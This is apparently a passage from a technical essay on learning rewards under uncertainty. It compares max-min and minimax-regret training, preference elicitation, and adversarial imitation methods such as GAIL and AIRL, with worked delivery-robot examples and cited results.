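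Developers already combine reward models by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that their formula approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. The version with the variance approximates the formula, and is exact if the scores are normally distributed. They recommend it as a default for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate, since even the variance has a typical error of about 71% with five models. But they point out that the approximation can produce a penalty that nothing in the evidence supports. In the last row, its value of −2.60 is lower than any of the ten models gave.

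The adversary hidden in an ordinary KL penalty cuts rewards according to how often the policy takes an action. This one cuts them where reward models disagree, so its choices contain some information about the reward itself, but none about mistakes that all the models share. If all ten models learned to prefer long answers, they would agree, and the adversary would not correct the error. The usual training data make shared mistakes harder to detect because they record only which answer people preferred. A slight preference then looks the same as a strong one, and the models can be far too confident. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident people were in each judgement.

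In Liu, Sun and Zheng's chatbot experiment, an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward only slightly, from 15.97 to 16.12. Max-Min reached 16.32 and ORPO reached 16.51.

### Estimating the correlation from labels

A designer can also use evidence to choose the correlation level *r*, which otherwise has to come from a guess or from a sweep over many settings. Liu, Sun and Zheng outline a method for this but do not test it. The designer samples *n* state-action pairs from the reference policy, obtains the true reward for each, and calculates the correlation *r̂* with the proxy. A standard formula due to Fisher gives a 95% confidence interval:

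$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(\hat r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big)$$

If 50 labels give a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68. With 500 labels, it runs from 0.43 to 0.56. The designer could train at the lower end, or let the adversary choose any value in the interval. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive steps of one run are far from independent, so real intervals should be wider.

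Knowing *r* more precisely does little to make the worst-case rewards plausible. Over the whole interval for *r* estimated from 50 labels, the delivery robot's worst-case reward for driving fast near people ranges from about −9.3 to −6.5, and the same figures would apply to blue floor tiles.

Reducing the labels to a single number also seems wasteful. Fifty labelled trips would probably show directly how much people value slow trips, fast trips and trips near people. They would be less useful for the dangerous option, driving fast near people, because operators do this on 1% of trips, so a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no examples.

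Careless labelling usually lowers the estimated correlation, which makes training more cautious than necessary. A worse problem arises if the labellers make the same mistake as the proxy. If engineers judged traffic by its speed, for example, their labels would correlate highly with a proxy based on speed, and the true reward could then fall outside the set. Training at the lower end of the interval doesn't prevent this, because it protects only against sampling error.

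### Judging a policy by its regret

Max-min training can give up a lot to protect against a reward under which every policy does badly. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between a direct route and a detour, and is not sure whether people want fast deliveries or want no robot in the building.

| Candidate reward | Return, direct | Return, detour | Regret, direct | Regret, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
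| Fast deliveries | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| No robot wanted | −100 | −99 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst for the policy | −100 | −99 | 1 | 6 |

Max-min training chooses the detour, which earns 6 points less than the other route if people want deliveries and only 1 point more if they don't. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. By that measure, the second candidate hardly matters, because neither route would please people who don't want a robot.

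Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{U}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R)\Big]$$

If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. In the example, the largest regret is 1 for the direct route and 6 for the other. A robot that could choose its route at random would lower its largest expected regret to 0.86 by taking the direct route with probability 6/7.

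Regret can be calculated without choosing a baseline. In the earlier table, action A has regrets of 0 and 1 and action B has regrets of 8 and 0, no matter where each feature's zero point is set. But regrets are only comparable across candidate rewards if the candidates share a common scale. If someone multiplied the second candidate reward by 20, A's largest regret would rise from 1 to 20, and the robot would choose B, whose largest regret would still be 8.

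The adversary now picks both a reward and a rival policy that is best under that reward. Regan and Boutilier call this reward the witness. A witness is more informative than a worst-case reward alone, because the rival shows what the agent should have done if the witness were the true reward. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) narrows the search for the rival by using the fact that it is always the best policy for some reward in the set.

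Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is still NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Robust planning for worst-case returns can often proceed one state at a time, but doing the same for regret would let the adversary change its reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier instead start with a short list of rewards and find the policy whose worst regret on that list is smallest. They then search the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until no reward in the set gives more regret than those already listed. A faster approximate version had an average error well under 10% in their tests.

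### Where regret still selects an odd reward

Regret removes rewards that are bad for every policy, but it also counts reward that a policy could have earned and didn't. A set that allows enormous penalties for rare behaviour usually allows enormous bonuses for it too.

In the delivery robot example, a careful policy can have a large regret even though it beats the human operators under every candidate reward. The policy always drives fast on the clear route, and max-min guarantees it a return of at least 0.35 over the unstructured correlation set with *r* at 0.5. But the set also contains a reward that gives 9.11 for driving fast near people and 0.35 for driving fast on the clear route. This reward meets all the conditions because the operators drive fast near people on only 1% of trips. Under it, the careful policy has a regret of 8.76 for not driving fast near people.

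The set also contains an almost opposite reward, which gives −8.02 for the same behaviour. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret balances the two rewards by driving fast near people on exactly half of its trips. Replacing worst-case return with regret would therefore make this robot much more dangerous. With the two linear features and the sign rule, only one reward remains in the set, and the careful policy has no regret under it.

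Witnesses can look artificial in simpler sets too. If each reward can lie anywhere in its own interval, every reward that affects the comparison is at an extreme in the witness. It is at the top of its interval where the rival spends more time than the agent, and at the bottom where the rival spends less.

Limiting the adversary to a ball around the proxy gives more believable results. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an adversary that can change the scores of a language model's answers to one prompt by a total of δ. The rival always gives the answer with the highest proxy score minus δ times the policy's probability of giving it. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1.8 and −3, the policy gives them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and δ is 1. The adversary raises the second answer's score to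 2.8. A person could more easily believe that the second answer is the best than that the third is. A max-min adversary with the same budget would lower the first answer's score, because the policy gives that answer most often.

Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest another use of regret, for designers who don't know *r*. For each value of *r*, they would measure the gap between the policy's worst-case return and the best worst-case return any policy could achieve, then minimise the largest gap. This would stop one very pessimistic value of *r* from dominating training. It would not make the rewards more plausible, because at each *r* the adversary would still minimise return over the same correlation set.

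Regret guarantees also depend on the set of candidate rewards. If the true reward is outside the set, a policy whose maximum regret over the set is zero can still be bad.

### Turning the witness into a question

A designer who finds an odd witness can ask someone about it. Regan and Boutilier build their method around this. They begin with an upper and a lower bound on the reward of every state-action pair and repeat the following steps:

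1. Find the policy with the smallest worst regret, along with its witness and the rival policy.
2. Stop if the regret is small enough.
3. Choose a state-action pair and ask whether its reward is at least *b*, the midpoint of its interval.
4. Use the answer to cut the interval in half.

They choose the pair by multiplying the width of each pair's interval by the time that either the agent or the rival spends there, and taking the largest result. If neither policy visits a pair, learning its reward can't reduce the current regret. They also tested a simpler rule, which is to always ask about the widest interval.

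People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so a question can instead offer them a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with a stated probability and the worst otherwise. Regan and Boutilier also suggest asking people to compare whole policies, stretches of behaviour, or summaries of how often important events occur. Such comparisons could avoid the common confusion of calling a state good because it leads to a good one.

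They tested the loop with simulated answers on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the worst regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was close to the best one after fewer than 50, but proving this took more questions. The method asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total to 16%, but regret fell more slowly.

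In a larger test, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. With the regret method, regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When max-min policies guided the questions instead, they covered 68% of the pairs and left more regret. After the first few questions, the regret method also produced better worst-case returns, even though the max-min method is designed to maximise them.

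Liu, Sun and Zheng propose, but have not tested, using the adversary's feature weights to guide revisions of the proxy and requests for feedback from people or stronger models. Their adversary minimises return, as the less efficient method did in Regan and Boutilier's test. A worst-case weight also doesn't show how uncertain that weight is, so a designer could ask about something already well understood. Regret looks like the better guide to what to ask, though the comparison is only suggestive because Regan and Boutilier's problems were small and their sets were intervals.

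Others have applied the idea to comparisons between behaviours. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) describes a method that picks pairs of robot paths by regret. In simulation it learned faster than a method that picked them by uncertainty about the weights, and its questions were easier to answer, but the researchers had not yet tried it with people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a method for language models that uses uncertainty instead. In one mode, it looks for the answer whose comparison with the current best answer is most uncertain. That can waste a question, because people's choice may be hard to predict simply because the two answers are about equally good.

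A few good questions can make up for a very loose set of rewards. The careful delivery robot had a worst regret of 8.76, under a witness that favoured driving fast near people. Suppose the designer asks the warehouse manager whether driving fast near people is better than driving fast on the clear route, and the manager says no. The worst regret drops to 1.63, and the new witness favours driving slowly near people. If the manager also says that this is no better than driving slowly on the clear route, the worst regret drops to zero, so the careful policy is the best one under every remaining reward.

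The remaining rewards still differ widely. The value of driving fast near people could be anything from −8.02 to 0.54, so the designer has found a good policy without finding out what the manager wants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) makes the general point that a small regret over one set of policies doesn't show that a program has learned a person's values, and that the bound may fail when the available policies change. For example, if the clear route closed, the designer would have to ask the manager more questions.

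### When people answer wrongly

Regan and Boutilier treat every answer as certain. Suppose the manager misunderstands the first question about the delivery robot and says that driving fast near people is better, then answers the second correctly. Every remaining reward ranks driving fast near people at least as high as anything else. The program would calculate a worst regret of zero for a robot that drove fast near people on every trip, and would stop asking questions.

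Someone who gets 1% of answers wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 questions. Halving an interval makes the error permanent, because later questions concern only the half that remains. Regan and Boutilier let people say they are unsure, which narrows the interval to a small range around the number in the question, but leave wrong answers to future work. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent learns from several unreliable sources. It proves that a standard kind of algorithm can lose more reward than necessary during learning if it treats all the feedback as ideal.

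A posterior tolerates mistaken answers better, because an answer can make a reward less likely without ruling it out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a posterior to add questions to inverse reward design. The designer picks which of several reward functions is best for the training environment, and the program updates its posterior after each choice. It selects questions that should reveal as much as possible about the true reward, including questions that distinguish between mediocre behaviours. In test environments, this worked substantially better than inferring the reward from a single proxy. The program could also infer a nonlinear true reward from questions about linear rewards, which are simple enough for the designer to read.

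## When the adversarial reward is a neural network

A neural network can represent purposes that nobody thought to list as features, so it is an obvious choice when the designer doesn't know what the proxy leaves out. But there is usually no formula for the worst reward a network can express, so the program has to search for it, typically by training two networks alternately. It takes a few steps to make the reward worse for the current policy, then a few steps to improve the policy under the new reward. The final reward is the adversary's last response to the policy as it was at that point in training.

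Most of what researchers know about such rewards comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's behaviour.

### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) starts from games like Syed and Schapire's, where the adversary chooses weights for known features. An agent trained this way may fail to imitate the expert if no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behavior. Ho and Ermon therefore let the reward be almost any function of the state and action.

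Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Let *D*(*s*,*a*) be the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the agent. The discriminator is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

and the agent's reward is −log *D*, which is higher for steps that look like the expert's. In each round, the program collects new behaviour from the agent, adjusts the discriminator by one gradient step, and then adjusts the policy slightly.

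For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s,a)+\mu_{\text{expert}}(s,a)}$$

The reward then depends only on how often the two policies visit each pair, as with the correlation set. Suppose the experts are the delivery robot's human operators, who take the clear route on 90% of trips and go near people on 10%.

| Agent's share of trips on the clear route | Reward, clear route | Reward, near people |
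|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.65 | 2.40 |

In the first row, the reward looks like a sensible preference for the clear route. In the last row, the agent has overshot, and someone reading the reward would conclude that the operators want the robot near people. When the agent matches the operators exactly, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the reward is log 2, or 0.69, for everything, so it contains no information about the goal.

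Ho and Ermon wanted a policy, not a description of the task, so this was not a failure by their standards. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the expert's behaviour need not be optimal under the discriminator's reward. In the last row of the table, for example, the best policy goes near people on every trip.

On the harder simulated control tasks, GAIL's policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with little expert data. On a task with a four-legged robot, two methods that used weighted features did worse than choosing actions at random. A more flexible reward can therefore produce a better policy while explaining less about the task.

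### Training a new agent on the final reward

In practice the match is never perfect, so the final reward is not completely flat. One can test whether it still describes the task by discarding the policy and training a new one from scratch on that reward. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from GAIL-style training consistently failed this test, even in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations.

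The final reward from GAIL-style training may fail to train a new policy from scratch. One proposed explanation is that these methods train in small steps. Older methods trained a policy to completion under each new reward, so there was good reason to expect that the final reward could train a good policy from scratch. GAIL-style methods use each reward only to improve a policy that is already partly trained. Early in training, a new agent makes mistakes that the old one stopped making long ago, and the final reward may be meaningless in the states those mistakes lead to.

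Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had noticed the same problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As training goes on, the reward network fits the latest behaviour and loses what it learned from earlier policies. To reduce this forgetting, they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds. Sapora and colleagues instead combined several reward networks, sometimes reset the policy to a random one, and used a more stable training objective. These changes significantly improved retraining. They also searched for a shaping term to help new agents learn faster, but such a term could make the reward harder to read.

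Even a reward that passes the retraining test can be misleading. *f-IRL* (2020) describes a method that learns a single stationary reward and tests it with an expert that spreads its time evenly over an area. The learned reward rises with distance from the corner where the agent starts. This increase only counteracts the agent's tendency to stay near its starting point, but a reader could easily think the expert wanted to reach the far corner. GAIL's discriminator showed a different pattern, which would not have produced even coverage.

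### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it would leave a usable reward behind. Their method is called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. In its simplest form, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where *f* is the learned function and π(*a*|*s*) is the agent's own probability of taking the action. At a perfect match the discriminator still outputs one half, but this now requires *f* to equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the robot example, *f* would be −0.11 for the clear route and −2.30 for the route near people, so it keeps the operators' preference.

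If the expert acts optimally under an entropy bonus, this *f* is the advantage of each action. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to learn a reward from demonstrations before adversarial training begins, since the expert's log-probability is a shaped version of the true reward. But such a reward is also just a record of the expert's habits, so if the operators avoided blue floor tiles by accident, *f* would penalise those tiles.

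The reward can also fail if the environment changes. In an example from Fu and colleagues, action *a* leads to a good state and action *b* to a bad one. A reward of 1 for choosing *a* and −1 for choosing *b* produces the same behaviour as rewarding the states. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on the action reward keeps choosing *a* and ends up in the bad state.

Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into two parts:

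$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here *g* is a reward that depends only on the state, and *h* is a potential that absorbs the shaping. They prove that *g* equals the true reward plus a constant, and *h* equals the best policy's value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- Each action leads to one definite next state.
- Training finds the optimal *f*, which requires demonstrations from an expert who is optimal under an entropy bonus.
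- The environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, and chains of links must connect all the states.

The proof equates two expressions for the advantage. At the optimum, *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*) must equal *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) for every possible move from *s* to *s*′. The difference between *h* and *V* must therefore be the same at every state reachable in one move from *s*. Because the states are linked, this difference is the same at all of them, so *h* and *V* differ only by a constant, and so do *g* and *r*.

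### A state-only reward that is still misleading

The last condition fails in the simple task described earlier, where an agent starts in a neutral state, moves to a good or a bad state, returns to neutral, and repeats this forever. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere. The good and bad states are linked to each other, but neither is linked to the neutral state.

Suppose γ is 1/2 and *g* is 1 in the neutral state, −1 in the good state and −2 in the bad state. This reward depends only on the state and gives every policy the same return as the original. It is the original plus shaping, with a potential of 2 in the good and bad states. AIRL could learn this reward even with perfect training, and a reader would think the designer wanted the agent in the neutral state.

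If someone changed the task so that the agent could stay in the neutral state, it would stay there, earning 1 at every step under *g* and nothing under the true reward. Fu and colleagues note that allowing the agent to stay put in every state can satisfy the condition, but the agent must be able to do this while the reward is being learned.

Later researchers have questioned whether the conditions are realistic. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe reports of poor transfer, which others have blamed on an overly idealised decomposability condition or on gaps in the recovery proof. Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition. They argue that, as γ approaches 1, the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if **P** − *I* has rank one less than the number of states, where **P** is the matrix of probabilities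 of moving between states under the best policy and *I* is the identity matrix.

The new rank condition is not sufficient in general. The neutral-good-bad task has three states and the matrix has rank 2, so it meets the condition, but the misleading reward still fits. The same thing happens at discount factors close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues also show that very large random transition matrices almost always meet their condition, and conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm, not from AIRL's design. Random matrices are an unrealistically easy case, because they let an agent jump from any state to almost any other. But their practical recommendation doesn't depend on the theorem. They suggest learning the reward with an algorithm that trains only on the agent's current behaviour, then training new agents with one that reuses old data, and report much better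 transfer from this combination. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) favours the data-reusing algorithm for imitating the expert in the original environment, so the algorithm that imitates best may not learn the best reward.

### How well AIRL's rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when it learned a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped advantage when it learned a state-action reward. When they then replaced the transition probabilities and trained new policies, the state-only reward led to the best possible policy, while the state-action reward led to one only slightly better than random.

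In a larger test, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze. During training a wall forced it to go around the left side, and in testing it had to go around the right. Only the agent using AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards rewarded the agent for following its old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a four-legged robot that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its legs, forcing it to move differently. With a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its two working legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. GAIL's policy, used on the altered robot without retraining, scored −58.8. An earlier adversarial method that judged whole runs scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one, so restricting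 the reward to states was not enough by itself.

These results are impressive for the policy, but they are weaker evidence that people can read neural rewards. In the control tasks, only the shaping term *h* was a neural network. The term meant to express the goal, *g*, was linear, so AIRL's best-known success also relied on a simple form for that term.

The restriction to states also hurts performance when the environment doesn't change. The next table gives returns for ordinary imitation, where higher is better.

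| Task | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −179.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,358.7 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,642.8 | 1,811.2 |

State-only rewards did slightly worse in the first three tasks and much worse in the last. Some purposes also can't be written as state-only rewards. In the traffic example, acceleration is the agent's action, so a reward that depends only on the cars' positions and speeds cannot directly penalise hard braking.

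A designer could split a worst-case reward into *g* and *h* in the same way, so that a reader could ignore the shaping, but the recovery result would no longer apply. AIRL can recover a goal because it assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal for that goal. A max-min adversary has only a reference policy, which is acceptable but may be far from optimal, and it chooses the most damaging reward rather than the one that best explains the data.

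### Inspecting a neural reward

If the reward has no simple form, a designer can try to work out afterwards what the network computes. This may be feasible because, as Michaud and colleagues argue, a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger on the way to the airport can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns. But an adversarial reward may not be a goal, so the argument may not apply to it. AIRL's state-action reward, for instance, is the logarithm of the expert's policy, so it is as complicated as the policy.

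Michaud and colleagues' own experiments show how inspection can work. In one, an agent had to reach a goal square that appeared in one of two corners, and they trained a network to predict the reward from images of the grid before and after each move. Saliency maps showed that the network mostly ignored the first image. The first image is needed to determine the true reward, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They guessed that the network predicted a reward of 1 whenever the second image showed no goal.

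They tested this guess with counterfactual inputs, which are images made by hand to separate one explanation from another. When they removed the goal from the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, it gave almost no reward for reaching the first. Both results confirmed the explanation that the saliency map had suggested.

But neither method predicted what an agent would do. In a version of the grid with two goals, the network's rewards were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent would have failed if the grid had contained an object that erased the goals. In the video game Seaquest, the network's rewards depended mostly on the score display. Removing the display made the rewards much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

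Michaud and colleagues trained their reward networks directly on the true reward rather than against a policy, and the networks still learned surprising rules. There is little reason to expect an adversarial reward network, which lacks such good training data, to learn less surprising ones.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) inspects an adversarially trained reward. The method takes a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows both with their average rewards. For example, if a car receives an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

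Researchers used AIRL to learn a reward for a small grid world in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building. In place of human readers, they trained a neural network on 800 comparisons between stretches of behaviour, each stretch described by 46 handwritten features. The network's predictions of the rewards for new stretches had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation.

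Part of the problem may have been the features or the amount of data. But Wehner and colleagues also describe the reward itself as noisy, with different values for situations that looked nearly the same. Any simple explanation of such a reward must leave something out. They tested only one reward in one environment, and a network's success or failure may be weak evidence of what people would understand.

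Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to read. Michaud and colleagues describe work by Russell and Santos (2019), who fitted decision trees to a reward function and measured which features mattered most in single states and overall. Russell and Santos argued that a reader could trust the explanation if the two rankings agreed. Michaud and colleagues object that the simpler model may leave out the flaws a designer is looking for. This problem seems especially serious for a worst-case reward, because its most important values can occur in very rare situations, which hardly affect a tree's average fit.

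A program can also learn the reward as a tree from the start, so there is no network for the tree to misrepresent. Wehner and colleagues cite several methods that do this, but warn that restricting the reward in this way can reduce performance. These methods learn from people's preferences or demonstrations, so it is an open question whether a tree would stay readable while an adversary kept changing it.

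Research on the internals of reward models for language models has barely begun and offers little help here. Developers usually train these models before training the policy, so a method that explains them well may still fail on a reward trained against a policy.

### Neural rewards in the max-min problem

Liu, Sun and Zheng say their max-min method extends naturally to neural rewards, but they have not tried it. Training the policy and the adversary in turn would take more computation and lose much of their current method's efficiency. They leave open how to do this at scale, and how to include structure that doesn't come from features, as in the tomato environment.

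Keeping a network inside the correlation set would be fairly easy. The program could subtract the network's average output on the reference data and the part that the proxy explains, then rescale the remainder to a variance of 1. The result is the *U* in the earlier formula, so *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) *U* has the required mean, variance and correlation on those data.

The worst-case reward is harder to find when it is a neural network. The closed form gives the exact minimum return if the occupancies are right, but a network's training can stop at a reward that is bad for the policy without being the worst one. The reported worst-case return would then be too high, and a policy could appear guaranteed to beat the reference policy when it isn't.

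A better search would not make the reward more plausible, because a network flexible enough to represent any reward would converge on the unstructured solution, including the −8.02 for driving fast on blue tiles. A smaller network might be unable to produce such a sharp penalty, but its limits would come from its size and design rather than from the designer's knowledge of the task.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also consider training without an adversary, by sampling many rewards at different correlation levels and maximising the average return. They suggest that diffusion models, which many image generators use, might produce the samples. A small sample could miss important possibilities, while a large one would make training much slower. The samples would also be plausible only if the diffusion model had learned from examples of plausible rewards, which someone would have to collect.
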